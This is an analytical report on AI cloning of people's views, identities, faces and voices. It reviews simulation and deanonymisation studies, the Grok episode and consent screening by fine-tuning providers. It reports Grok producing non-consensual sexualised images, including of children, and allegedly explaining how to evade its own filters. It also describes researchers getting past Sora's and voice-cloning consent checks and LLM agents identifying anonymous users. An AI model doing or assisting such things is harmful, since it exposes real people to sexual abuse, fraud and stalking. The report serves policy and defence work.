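A model can imitate someone's prose and still be wrong about what the person thinks. Social scientists have tested more directly whether models get a person's views right, because they hope to use simulated people in surveys and experiments.

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues had an AI interview 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. The participants also filled in surveys, and repeated them two weeks later. The study first appeared in 2024, but its current version uses 2026 models. In the main tests, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 received information about a participant in its prompt and predicted that person's answers to 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a standard survey of American opinion. The researchers removed questions that overlapped closely with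 the interview or with other survey questions.

| Method | Answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| The most common answer for everyone | 59.3% |
| Prompting with demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Prompting with the interview | 69.4% |
| Prompting with the interview and surveys | 72.8% |
| A model fine-tuned on other participants, with the target's interview and surveys | 75.2% |
| The participants' own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

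Prompting with the interview and surveys closed about two-thirds of the gap between the accuracy of guessing the most common answer and the consistency with which participants repeated their own answers. When Park and colleagues removed 80 percent of each interview, accuracy fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 percent. Bullet-point summaries without the participants' own phrasing scored 68.7 percent, so accuracy depended far more on the content of the interviews than on their wording.

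Park and colleagues fine-tuned an open-weight model on self-reports from people other than the target and those people's answers to the same questions, which taught it how circumstances and opinions tend to go together. The model received information about the target only through the prompt, so it was not fine-tuned to imitate any one participant. Fine-tuning raised its score by about six points, from 69.0 percent.

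Choices about money were harder to predict. In five games with real payments, richer information about a person did not significantly improve the predictions made by prompting, which were no better than assuming everyone would make the average choice. A simulation that predicts someone's opinions well may therefore predict their response to a financial offer poorly.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, found weaker results for opinions too. They use "digital twin" to mean a language model set up to answer as a specific real person. For the main version, they prompted a commercial model with each person's earlier answers to more than 500 questions, although their summary describes the twins as "trained" on those answers. They then ran 19 new studies with the same people, covering 164 outcomes such as willingness to share a news article or apply for a job.

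On a scale where 1 means perfect accuracy, the twins scored 0.748. The same model scored 0.746 with demographic facts alone and 0.734 with no information about the person, while random answers scored 0.629. Peng and colleagues also measured how well the twins captured differences between people, such as whether people who were more willing to share an article had twins that were also more willing. The average correlation was 0.20, compared with 0.145 with demographic facts alone. They also tried other models, including one fine-tuned on the survey data, but prompting an ordinary model gave the best correlation, 0.232.

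Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of measure. In the original version of their study, Park and colleagues reported that simulations were 85 percent as consistent with participants' answers as the participants were themselves. Peng and colleagues point out that the high correlations in that study compare a person's answers across many questions, while the correlations in their own study compare many people on each question. A correlation across questions can be high because the model has learned which answers are popular. If nearly everybody trusts doctors more than politicians, a simulation that does the same will look accurate without revealing anything about the individual.

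Park and colleagues have since tested this objection. A simulation given only demographic facts matched the real person's answers 61 percent of the time and matched those of a generic simulation, given no personal information, 75 percent of the time. A simulation given interviews and surveys matched the person 73 percent of the time and the generic simulation 64 percent. Detailed self-reports therefore captured something individual, at least on standard opinion questions and with a newer model. Peng and colleagues used mostly unfamiliar questions, which come closer to testing how well a simulation predicts someone's reaction to something new.

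Participants in both projects had volunteered hours of information about themselves. Someone trying to simulate an unwilling target would usually have to rely on public posts or private messages, which may not cover the relevant subjects.

### Inferring facts and linking accounts

Language models can infer personal details from someone's public posts without being fine-tuned on that person. In *Beyond Memorization*, an early demonstration, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) gave general models the posts of real Reddit users and had them infer attributes such as location, income and sex. The models' first guess was right up to 85 percent of the time, and one of their top three guesses was right up to 95 percent of the time. Human investigators cost about 100 times as much and took 240 times as long. Anonymising the text did not effectively prevent the inferences.

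By 2026, researchers had moved from guessing people's attributes to finding their names. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) again used ready-made models. One experiment covered 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, whose profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages. The researchers removed names, links and other direct identifiers, then gave a description of each user to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent correctly identified 226 users (67 percent), and about 90 percent of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

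The researchers also tried the agent on interviews with scientists, which Anthropic had published with some details removed. Of the 33 scientists who had discussed their past research, the agent appeared to identify nine correctly and two wrongly. The researchers had to check these matches by hand and could not confirm them all.

Another experiment worked in the opposite direction, closer to what a stalker would do, by starting from 987 people's LinkedIn profiles and looking for their forum accounts among about 89,000 candidates. When the researchers had the system give fewer answers so that 99 percent of its matches were right, it found 45.1 percent of the accounts. An older statistical method found 0.1 percent at the same level of reliability.

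The system did much worse when it had less information. In a test that used only people's opinions about films in different Reddit communities, it linked 2.8 percent of users at 99 percent reliability. At 90 percent reliability, it linked 3.1 percent of those who had mentioned one film in both places, but 48.1 percent of those who had mentioned ten or more. Someone who posts often under a pseudonym is therefore much easier to trace than someone who posts occasionally. When the researchers split each user's Reddit history into two periods a year apart, the system matched about a third of users at 99 percent reliability.

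Real anonymous accounts are probably harder to identify than those in the forum tests, as Lermen and colleagues acknowledge. The test accounts belonged to people who had linked them to their professional profiles, so they were not trying hard to hide. Every search in the main tests also had a correct match to find. If the target has no second account, any match will be wrong, so a search covering many such people would produce a larger share of false matches than the headline figures suggest.

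### What fine-tuning adds to profiling

Staab and Lermen and their colleagues got these results without training a model on anyone. An agent with web access can also find information that the target never wrote down, while an adapter is limited to what its base model and training texts contain. Someone trying to find out where a forum user lives therefore has little obvious reason to start with fine-tuning.

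Adapters also tend to invent facts. Deng tested adapters and a retrieval system on 50 fictional people, each with a short history of conversations, by asking about facts that were in the history and others that were not. When both systems were instructed to indicate when a fact was missing from the history, the retrieval system did so for 99 percent of the missing facts and the adapters for 53 percent. Without the instruction, the adapters did so for 9 percent. A profile built with an adapter might include a false allergy or a city where the person never lived.

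Adapters recalled more of the facts that were present, 71 percent against 35 percent for retrieval, so training has some advantage over a simple search of someone's messages. But the retrieval system supplied only five passages at a time. None of the main set-ups put the whole history in the prompt, though it was short enough to fit.

Park and colleagues got the clearest gain from fine-tuning, six points, by training on other participants' answers. A company or political campaign with enough survey data might do something similar. A rule against making a model of one identifiable person would not cover this, because it doesn't involve training on the target. A conventional statistical method that also learned from other participants' answers reached 72.6 percent, almost the same as prompting a language model with interviews and surveys.

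Fine-tuning can also bring out personal data that a model memorised during its original training. But restricting fine-tuning would not prevent most profiling, because people can already infer personal details and link accounts by prompting an existing model. Data-protection law is better suited to profiling because it can cover the use of personal information whether or not anyone fine-tunes a model.

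## Copying a face or voice without any training

Image models can copy a face from one photo, and speech models can copy a voice from a few seconds of audio, so fine-tuning is no longer needed for many purposes. A language model can likewise imitate someone's writing from a few of their real emails pasted into the prompt, without any change to its weights.

### From one photo to a new picture

The original form of reference conditioning for faces adds two parts to a diffusion model. The first is an encoder, often a face-recognition network like those researchers use to score likeness, which turns the photo into a vector of several hundred numbers. The second is a set of extra attention layers that feed this vector into the model as it generates the picture.

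Attention is the operation that brings outside information into each patch of the unfinished picture. The model computes a query for every patch, and a key and a value for every word of the caption. Each patch receives a weighted average of the values, with the largest weights on words whose keys best match its query. Reference conditioning turns the photo's vector into a few additional items with their own keys and values, and adds a second average:

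output = softmax(Q K_textᵀ / √d) V_text + λ softmax(Q K_faceᵀ / √d) V_face

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, d is the length of a key, and softmax turns the match scores into weights that add up to 1. The user sets λ. When λ is zero, the photo has no effect, and at high values the face may override the rest of the request.

A developer must train the encoder and the extra layers on photos of a great many people, but only once. For each new person, the system runs the encoder, and no weights change. However, the vector tends to leave out details such as lighting, hair and age, because a recognition network has to give similar vectors for the same person when these differ. The vector also contains little information about the person's body.

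Image-editing models keep far more of the original photo, because they take in the photo itself. They split it into patches and process these alongside the patches of the new picture, so every part of the output can draw on every part of the original. The user types what to change, and the model makes that change and leaves the rest mostly as it was.

A model that edits a photo to change someone's clothes doesn't need to learn the face, because the face is already in the photo. Kamachee and colleagues describe an older, related method called inpainting, in which a diffusion model regenerates one region of a picture. People were already using it after 2022 to make sexual images from ordinary photos.

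"Nudifier" apps sell this kind of edit to people with no technical knowledge. Ding and colleagues cite a 2026 count by the watchdog group Tech Transparency Project, which found 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could undress a person in a photo. People had downloaded these apps more than 705 million times, though that figure doesn't show how many used them to undress anyone. Developers rarely disclose which model their apps run.

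### Where a trained adapter still does better

A single photo shows a head from one angle with one expression. When the new picture has to show a profile, a laugh or a turning body, the model has to make up the details the photo lacks, and those details can differ from one picture to the next.

The video experiments by Pinon and colleagues fit this pattern. An adapter barely improved the likeness in ordinary dance clips but helped much more when the movements came from another person. The trained profiles that Ren and colleagues tested also made closed models' pictures look more like the subject.

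Other results suggest that the advantage of training an adapter is shrinking. *MYSTIQUE* reproduced a face more closely when given more photos, still without training on the person, so some of that advantage may come from using more photos. *LoFA* generates an adapter without a training run for the new person.

Training therefore still helps someone who wants a long series of consistent pictures or a video with difficult movement. But it is no longer needed to make one altered photo, which is enough to humiliate somebody.

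### Voices from seconds of sound

Speech synthesis has gone through a similar change. Developers used to record one speaker for hours to build a synthetic voice. Later systems fine-tuned a multi-speaker model on minutes of the target's speech, as the first version of Apple's Personal Voice did.

Some newer systems copy a voice with a speaker vector, which works much like the face vector. An encoder trained to distinguish speakers summarises the pitch, timbre and accent in a clip as a vector, and the speech model takes that vector as an extra input when it generates speech from new text.

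Others continue the recording. A compression program first turns sound into tokens, and a model learns to predict the next token, as a language model does with text. To clone a voice, the system supplies the clip's tokens a_1 to a_n, the clip's transcript x and the new text y, and the model generates further tokens according to

p(a_{n+1}, …, a_m | x, y, a_1, …, a_n)

In the training recordings, the same person usually spoke the whole sentence, so the most likely continuation is the new text in the same voice. The generated speech often keeps the echo of the room and the speaker's mood too. Microsoft researchers described a system of this kind, VALL-E, in 2023. They trained it on 60,000 hours of English speech, and it could then copy a new speaker's voice from a three-second recording.

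Listeners have trouble telling such voice clones from the people they copy. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) found that participants judged a clone and the real voice to be the same person about 80 percent of the time, and recognised an AI voice as artificial only about 60 percent of the time. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (2025), Lavan and colleagues found that listeners judged 58 percent of clones to be human, against 62 percent of real voices. The listeners in these tests didn't know the speakers. A close relative knows the voice much better, but may hear only a few seconds of it over a poor phone line.

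### The Grok episode

The largest documented case of abuse with one-photo tools began in late December 2025. It involved Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, which has a public account on Musk's social network, X. Users could reply to a stranger's photo and ask Grok to put the person in a bikini. Grok would then post the altered picture in the same thread, where the person's followers could see it.

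On 31 December, Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a *New York Times* investigation (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), counted more than 4.4 million images posted by Grok's account in the nine days from then through 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before.

Every figure for the sexualised share of those images comes from a sample, because nobody looked at all of them. Conger and colleagues ran 525,000 images through two AI models, one to find women and one to find sexual content, and checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a group that studies online abuse, took a random sample of 20,000. In *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the research group AI Forensics, Bouchaud (2026) used a Google model to describe another 20,000 and checked 100 of them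 by hand.

| Estimate | Dates of the images | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 1–7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
| CCDH | 29 December–8 January | Anyone in a sexual pose, in underwear or swimwear, or covered in suggestive fluid | 65% |
| Bouchaud | 25 December–1 January | Anyone in minimal clothing | 53% |

Differences in dates and definitions probably explain much of the spread. TechSpot reports an even higher estimate of 85 percent, by the researcher Genevieve Oh.

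CCDH's totals are the most widely quoted. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, the group found 12,995 sexualised images in its sample and estimated from them that about 3 million of the 4.6 million images Grok made in the period were sexualised. The sample also included 101 sexualised images of children, from which the group estimated a total of more than 23,000. With only 101 cases, sampling error alone leaves a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes of "at least" 23,000, but that figure is the middle of the range.

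The figure of 3 million images is only a rough measure of abuse. Particle.news notes that CCDH did not examine the original photos or the requests, or establish who had consented. Musk's bikini picture, for example, would fit CCDH's definition. The total also counts images rather than people, and one person may appear in many of them. Even if half of the images were harmless, more than a million would remain from 11 days. For comparison, Conger and colleagues report that the best-known deepfake site held 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023.

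Most of the targets weren't famous. Bouchaud found recognisable public figures in only 6 percent of the images. In one thread, a teenager posted a picture of herself with an innocent request, and men in the replies asked Grok for sexual versions, which it made. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of 80,366 posts over 41 days on the forum 4chan, describes a similar move away from celebrities. Tools that need only one photo make it easier to target people who aren't famous. Training an adapter takes some effort, which is easier to justify for a famous subject because many people may download the result, while an edit takes the same few seconds whoever is in the picture.

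### What the company and the regulators did

On 8 January, X restricted image generation by Grok's account to paying users, and the number of images fell sharply. But Ding and colleagues point out that one model can have several interfaces, and free users could still reach this one through Grok's website, its app and other parts of X. On 14 January, X announced that Grok would stop editing photos of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for paying users. A week later, Conger and colleagues found that the account mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still produced images of people in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The new limits didn't apply to the app or the website, where users could still make sexual images in private.

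Removal was also slow. On 15 January, 29 of the 101 images of children in CCDH's sample were still publicly available on X, according to Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research*.

Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok in January and restored access within about three weeks, after the company promised changes. Other authorities opened investigations, most of which have moved slowly. Canada's privacy commissioner concluded in June that Grok had broken the country's privacy law. Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opened a case on 12 January and can fine the company up to 10 percent of its worldwide revenue. The case was still open in October, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). Ofcom had narrowed it to illegal content and had made no provisional finding.

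The European Commission hadn't reached a decision by early December. Vergnolle argues that EU law already required X to assess the danger in advance, because very large platforms must report each year on the risks their services create. X had filed three such reports without assessing Grok in any of them. In one, it rated the spread of child sexual abuse material on the platform a "low risk item".

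On 23 November, Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, which now owns both X and xAI. The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026) reports the states' allegations that executives removed standard safeguards to attract users, and that Grok can still make non-consensual sexual images and explains how to get around its own filters. No court has ruled on these allegations. The company replied with a long statement about protecting children, as Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*. A Reuters test, cited in The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), gives some support to the claim that Grok's safeguards remained weak. In the test, Grok produced sexualised pictures even when the user said that the subject had not consented.

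### What a rule has to cover

A law against training a model on one identifiable person would have covered none of Grok's images, because nobody trained anything on the people in them. It also would not cover nudifier apps that edit an uploaded photo, or voice clones made from a short clip. Someone whose adapter became illegal could often use one of these image tools to make a picture that served the same purpose.

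A rule about the output, unlike a restriction on fine-tuning, also covers images made without any training. A ban on making sexual images of a real person without their consent applies whether the maker trained an adapter, edited a photo with a chatbot or used ordinary photo software. But it takes effect only once an image exists, so it doesn't cover someone who has trained adapters of classmates but not yet used them.

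Rules about purpose can apply earlier, but much depends on whose purpose counts. Ding and colleagues compare two state laws. Tennessee's applies to tools designed to produce the forbidden material, so it covers a nudifier app before the app has any customers but is hard to apply to a chatbot with many other uses. Arkansas's lets the state sue the provider of an image tool that someone has used to make a deepfake, if the provider lacked reasonable safeguards. It applies equally well to an app and a general chatbot, but only after someone has misused the tool.

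Laws that regulate sharing leave a different gap. In Britain, the Online Safety Act treats an AI picture posted on a social network like any other post. But *Ofcom's investigations into AI platforms*, a note by the law firm Katten, explains that the Act doesn't cover a chatbot that users talk to one-on-one, unless it can generate pornography or search multiple websites.

One-photo tools are arguably the smaller problem for regulators. Many of them run on a company's servers, so the company keeps controls that a downloaded file lacks and can check for consent before cloning a voice. When OpenAI released its image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022, it kept the weights private, filtered the training data and blocked the names of celebrities. Kamachee and colleagues note that researchers got past some of these safeguards, but know of no large-scale use of the system to make sexual images of particular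 people. An open-weight model released a few months later had a filter that users could switch off, and it became a standard tool for making such images.

Some of the Grok episode supports this argument. X reduced the number of these images within days once it chose to, and governments had a company to investigate, block and sue. The company can also act against its own customers. *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes* (Moon, 2026) describes the company's lawsuit in July against a man who had made sexualised images of adults and children. But hosting makes supervision possible without guaranteeing it. According to internal documents that Vergnolle cites, Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. Regulators with large powers were still gathering evidence ten months after the worst of the episode.

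Face encoders, editing models and voice-cloning models are also available as open weights, and a user who runs them at home is as hard to supervise as one who trains an adapter there. If hosted services tighten their controls, some of their users will probably switch to open-weight models.

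## Screening by companies that sell fine-tuning

A company that sells hosted fine-tuning receives the photos, recordings or texts before training begins. It also has some information about the customer, and it often keeps the finished model on its own servers, where it can monitor the model's use.

OpenAI, a well-known seller of fine-tuning, is leaving the business. It stopped taking new fine-tuning customers on 7 May 2026, and on 2 July it shut out existing customers who hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new jobs until 6 January 2027. Their finished models will keep working until OpenAI retires the base models, which it will do on 14 January for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. OpenAI gives no reason for the closure in its timeline.

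Other companies still offer the service. In May, Tessl, which sells tools to software developers, reported that business customers could fine-tune Google's models, and Anthropic's through Amazon. For speech, Microsoft sells fine-tuning on a speaker's recordings, and ElevenLabs, which specialises in synthetic voices, describes a similar service in *Professional Voice Cloning*. For images, users trained 446,000 adapters on the largest sharing site in 2024, which gives an idea of how many jobs a provider may have to screen.

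### From the account to the records

Providers can screen customers when they open an account, asking for an email address, a payment card or a passport before deciding whether to accept them. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Brookman, 2025), testimony to a US Senate subcommittee on behalf of the non-profit Consumer Reports, recommends that voice-cloning companies collect card details as well as names and emails, so that they can trace fraudulent audio to a user. Users can evade this by paying with a stolen card. Customers who give their real names can still upload photos of an ex-partner, so identity checks work mainly by making people afraid of being traced.

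The provider can then screen the upload. Software can look for nudity, estimate the ages of the people shown, compare files with databases of known abuse images, and search captions and texts for threats. The provider accepts the job, refuses it or passes it to a human reviewer. Screening stops someone who uploads nude pictures, but a likeness model needs only ordinary portraits. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) note in *TAMPERBENCH* that harmless-looking data can also defeat content screening for language models.

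Limits on the size of the training job do little to protect a single target, because copying a face takes only a few photos and some minutes of training. OpenAI allows each organisation 20 voices made from recordings, and xAI's *Custom Voices* allows 30 per team. Someone cloning one person would not reach these caps, though they would slow down someone cloning hundreds of strangers. A provider can also add its own safety examples during training. Hossain and colleagues point out that such defences require central control over the fine-tuning, so they mainly suit companies that host it. The examples help a language model keep refusing harmful requests, but they don't remove a likeness.

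Where the finished model is kept matters more. ElevenLabs doesn't let customers download their voice clones, so it can still disable one after a complaint. A provider that gives customers the adapter, the file of weights produced by fine-tuning, can't control how it is used afterward.

A provider that keeps the fine-tuned model on its own servers can test it before giving the customer access. It sends the model prompts and checks the outputs for nudity, threats, or answers that the base model would have refused to give. A March 2026 thread on OpenAI's user forum is about a job that failed during a "moderation eval" labelled "refusals", which suggests that OpenAI runs a test of this kind. A model trained to imitate one person can easily pass, because a portrait or a friendly email is harmless in itself. Testing whether the model reproduces one person's face would also flag every honest customer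 who had successfully trained a model to do so.

Output filters have more information to use, because the provider has both the request and the result. The provider can block a combination, such as a customer-trained face on a nude body. A ban on all sexual images of customer-trained faces is one of the more dependable rules against non-consensual intimate images, because it doesn't require knowing who consented. It works only as long as the filter recognises the images, and it also turns away adults who did consent. Fraud is harder to filter. Brookman recommends blocking phrases common in scams, but a forged voice asking a colleague to approve an invoice uses ordinary business language.

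After something goes wrong, a provider that has kept the upload, the consent recording and a log of outputs can link a complaint to an account, delete the model and answer a court order. ElevenLabs says it can instantly trace any audio from its models to the user who generated it. OpenAI doesn't allow custom voices under Zero Data Retention, its arrangement for customers who don't want it to store their content. Even with good records, the victim has to find the forgery and work out which company's model produced it. Watermarks, which are hidden signals in the output, can help, but Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) warn in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* that relatively simple processing can remove or degrade them.

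### Consent is not in the data

A company that sells fine-tuning can't screen for consent by filtering the uploaded photos, because the photos don't show whether the person in them agreed to the training. If a woman uploads photos of herself and a stalker uploads the same photos, the filter gives both uploads the same score, so any threshold that blocks him also blocks her. A more accurate filter wouldn't solve this problem.

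A filter can still detect signs that may accompany abuse, such as screenshots from a social network, school uniforms, or an account that uploads many different faces. But parents have photos of their children in uniform, and a wedding photographer has photos of hundreds of people. These signs can justify asking the customer about the photos, but they aren't enough to establish abuse.

Providers therefore need evidence from outside the data. For faces, the obvious evidence is a live selfie. The customer turns on a camera and follows instructions, such as turning their head, so software can check that a live person is present. A face-recognition program then compares the selfie with each uploaded photo. If enough photos match, the provider concludes that the customer is the person in them.

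OpenAI used a check like this when it launched its video app Sora in September 2025. Users who wanted to appear in generated videos first had to record their own face and voice. Reality Defender, a company that sells deepfake detection, said it got past the check within 24 hours using public footage of well-known people. Brookman also cites reports of software that swaps a face and voice in real time, which lets a forger respond to instructions during a live check.

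For voices, the equivalent of a selfie check is a spoken phrase. The speaker reads a sentence aloud, speech-recognition software checks the words, and a second program compares the voice with the one in the uploaded audio. If the sentence states that the speaker agrees to the cloning, the recording, unlike a selfie, is also evidence of consent.

A provider can screen for listed public figures without the customer's help by blocking their names or comparing uploaded faces and voices with stored examples. Name filters are weak against fine-tuning because DreamBooth captions identify the person by an arbitrary string of letters rather than a name. Lists also leave out nearly everyone, including most of the people in the Grok images.

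A signed release can cover what the other methods miss, including the subject's consent to use by someone else and the limits of that consent. An actor's contract, for example, can name the film and the end date. But a provider that receives a scanned signature can't easily tell who signed it, and any email it sends to check with the subject may go to an address the customer supplied. Releases work better between companies that know each other and can sue each other. Brookman suggests that voice companies consider supervising each cloning job, under a contract that specifies who is liable for misuse.

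Text has no good equivalent of the selfie check. A provider could ask the customer to write a few paragraphs and compare them with the upload, but authorship classifiers make mistakes, and the customer could have a language model write the paragraphs. Access to an email account is weak evidence that the customer wrote the uploaded text, because an inbox contains other people's messages. Public writing is even easier to obtain, because anyone can buy a novelist's books and upload them, as Chakrabarty and colleagues did.

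### Checks on voice cloning in practice

Voice companies have done the most to include consent in their written procedures. Some of the services below fine-tune a model, while others copy a voice from a short clip without training.

| Service | Method | Who may be cloned | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, professional voice | Fine-tuning | A speaker who has consented | Recorded consent statement, matched to the voice in the training data |
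| ElevenLabs, professional clone | Fine-tuning on at least 30 minutes of audio | Only the account holder | Voice verification before training |
| OpenAI, voice from a recording | Copying a clip of up to 60 seconds | A speaker who has consented; approved customers only | Fixed consent phrase, matched to the clip |
| xAI, custom voice | Copying a clip of up to 120 seconds | Only the person making the clone | Phrase read live, matched to the clip |

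ElevenLabs won't make a professional clone of anyone but the account holder, even if the other person agrees. Someone who wants to lend their voice to a friend has to verify it on their own account and share it from there. This means the company only has to check that two voices match and never has to judge a release form. The rule suits narrators and podcasters, but not someone who has already lost their voice to illness, like the speaker in *Banking on My Voice*.

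OpenAI publishes its consent phrase in 16 languages, and the recording must contain only that phrase. A fixed phrase makes the consent explicit, but it also gives a forger unlimited time to prepare a fake. xAI has the customer read a phrase while its software transcribes it, which makes a prepared recording harder to use if the phrase changes each time. xAI says every custom voice goes through this check, but its technical documentation also describes a way for large business customers to create a voice from their own software, where the only required item is the audio file. xAI may check those customers in some other way. At the corresponding step, Microsoft requires a consent recording, the speaker's name and the company's name.

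Outside tests matter because published rules don't show how well the checks work. In March 2025, researchers at Consumer Reports used six free or cheap voice-cloning products to try to clone a colleague's voice from publicly available audio. Brookman reports that they succeeded easily with four, because those companies only required them to tick a box or make a similar statement confirming that they had the right to use the voice. ElevenLabs was one of the four, although its fine-tuned clones require verification. Its faster service, which copies a voice without training, now accepts as little as ten seconds of audio.

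The other two products required the customer to speak. One required a live recording, but the researchers got past it by playing audio from a computer, according to NBC Miami. The other, from the audio-editing company Descript, was the only one with a somewhat effective safeguard. It required a specific consent statement, which is hard to fake without first cloning the voice on another service. The effectiveness of a strict company's check therefore depends partly on how careful its competitors are.

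Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* found that four of the six companies failed to take basic steps. The researchers got past five, including one whose product they could fool by playing a recording. They chose the small sample to represent a range of practices, so the result is not an estimate for the whole market. It does show that identity checks and consent checks are separate, since Descript had the strongest consent check but was one of four companies that asked only for a name, an email address or both.

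A later test suggests that a company can add a check that gives little protection. Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026), which law students at UCLA prepared for state attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission, describes tests of a product from one of the four companies that had relied on a ticked box. By July 2026, the product displayed a script for the speaker to read, but the testers found that it accepted any words and that uploading an audio file avoided the script. They cloned the voices of a private person and a former president, and the product generated audio for every scam message they tried, including a fake call from a grandchild in jail. Cloning was available on a plan advertised at $19 a month.

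These accusations cover a single company and come from an advocacy group, Consumer Federation of America, that wants regulators to act. Still, the group makes a useful legal argument that presenting an ineffective safeguard as real protection deceives consumers. Under that argument, a check that exists only for show would expose the company to liability.

### How many alarms would be false

Even a fairly accurate filter can be wrong most of the time when it raises an alarm, because abusive jobs may be rare. Suppose a provider receives 100,000 fine-tuning jobs a year and 2 percent of them are abusive. Its filter detects 90 percent of the abusive jobs and wrongly flags 5 percent of the honest ones. These numbers are hypothetical, but they show how the arithmetic works:

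- Abusive jobs caught: 2,000 × 0.90 = 1,800
- Honest jobs flagged: 98,000 × 0.05 = 4,900
- Share of flags that are correct: 1,800 ÷ (1,800 + 4,900) = 27 percent

The filter misses 200 abusive jobs, and almost three of every four customers it flags have done nothing wrong. Most of the false alarms come from the sheer number of honest customers, so the result changes a great deal with the share of abusive jobs:

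| Abusive share of jobs | Abusive jobs caught | Honest jobs flagged | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 180 | 4,990 | 3% |
| 2% | 1,800 | 4,900 | 27% |
| 20% | 18,000 | 4,000 | 82% |

The same filter's flags would be correct much more often at a service that attracts many abusers than at a general one. If 2 percent of fine-tuning jobs were abusive, the provider would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 5 percent to about 0.2 percent for nine in ten flags to be correct.

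Human reviewers can't easily resolve the flagged jobs. At ten minutes each, 6,700 jobs would take more than 1,100 hours to review, and the reviewers would have the same photos the filter used, with no more information about whether the person pictured consented.

*Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) tested an AI agent that screens fine-tuning jobs, although for a different kind of misuse than targeting a real person. The agent received a customer's training data, the original model and the fine-tuned one. It could question both models, and it gave each job a risk score. Across more than 1,400 audits, covering eight kinds of attack and five harmless models, it detected 56.2 percent of the attacks with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. Basic content moderation of the training data could not detect these attacks.

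At those rates, the hypothetical provider would catch 1,124 abusive jobs, miss 876, and flag 980 honest ones. About 53 percent of its flags would be correct, twice the share for the filter above. The false-alarm rate might be different for real customers, because the test included only five harmless models. The attacks in the test were also attempts to make a language model behave harmfully. An auditor can recognise harmful answers, but an adapter that writes like someone's colleague may not give any.

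Bengio and colleagues recommend layers of safeguards, so that one can stop what another misses. Suppose a provider runs three independent checks that each catch 70 percent of abusive jobs and wrongly flag 5 percent of honest ones. If it refuses every job that any check flags, it catches 1 − 0.3³ ≈ 97 percent of abusive jobs. But it also refuses 1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14 percent of honest customers, or about 14,000 people. Real checks are less independent. A good voice clone can defeat two at once by reading the consent phrase correctly and matching the uploaded recording.

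A provider would refuse fewer honest customers if it ran its checks in sequence, using the filter only to decide whom to ask for a live selfie or a signed release. Suppose 95 percent of the honest customers it flags pass this second step, along with 10 percent of the abusers. The provider would then refuse 1,620 abusive jobs and 245 honest ones. It would still catch 81 percent of all abuse, and 87 percent of its refusals would be correct. Most of this accuracy comes from the second step, because it uses evidence that was not in the upload.

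### The privacy cost of matching

To match a face or a voice, a provider has to compute a numerical description of it. Microsoft, for example, has described comparing voiceprints from the consent recording with voiceprints from randomly chosen training audio. A company that stores millions of these descriptions is an attractive target for thieves, and people whose descriptions leak can't change their face or voice the way they could change a password.

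If the hypothetical provider demanded a selfie for every job, it would scan the faces of the customers behind 98,000 honest jobs to find 2,000 abusive ones. Asking for a selfie only when a job is flagged would reduce the total from 100,000 scans to 6,700. When a job is abusive, the check also processes the face of the person in the photos, who agreed to neither the training nor the scan. A register of private people who don't want anyone to train models on them would have to store their faces or voices permanently, and stalking victims would be among the most likely to join.

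Matching software also makes mistakes. If it wrongly rejected 1 percent of honest customers, requiring a selfie for every job would turn away 980 of them. Someone whose face has changed through illness, surgery or age may not match their old photos. A parent, carer or hired photographer will always fail the check, even with the subject's agreement, so a provider that serves them also has to accept releases.

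Laws and contracts limit the practice as well. In May 2026, xAI offered custom voices only in the United States, excluding Illinois. It gave no reason, but Illinois has a strict law that lets people sue companies for collecting their face or voice data without written consent. The July 2025 version of Microsoft's code of conduct for its AI services required customers to get special approval before using them to identify or verify people by face or voice, so a small company would have needed that approval to build its consent check on them.

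A provider can reduce the risk by deleting the numerical descriptions as soon as it has compared them and keeping only the result, but it then has less evidence if a victim later disputes the match. For voices, keeping the spoken consent statement is a reasonable compromise because the recording documents the agreement. A selfie is weaker evidence of consent, since it shows only that somebody was present.

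Screening is easiest to justify for services that specialise in faces or voices, because almost every job concerns a real person and a clone can do immediate harm. Providers of general language models, where most customers upload things like support tickets or code, would do better to ask for proof only when the data appears to come from one individual. Strict checks may also drive honest customers to open-weight models. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues that restrictions without a supervised alternative move activity to places with less oversight.

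## Open models built to resist retraining

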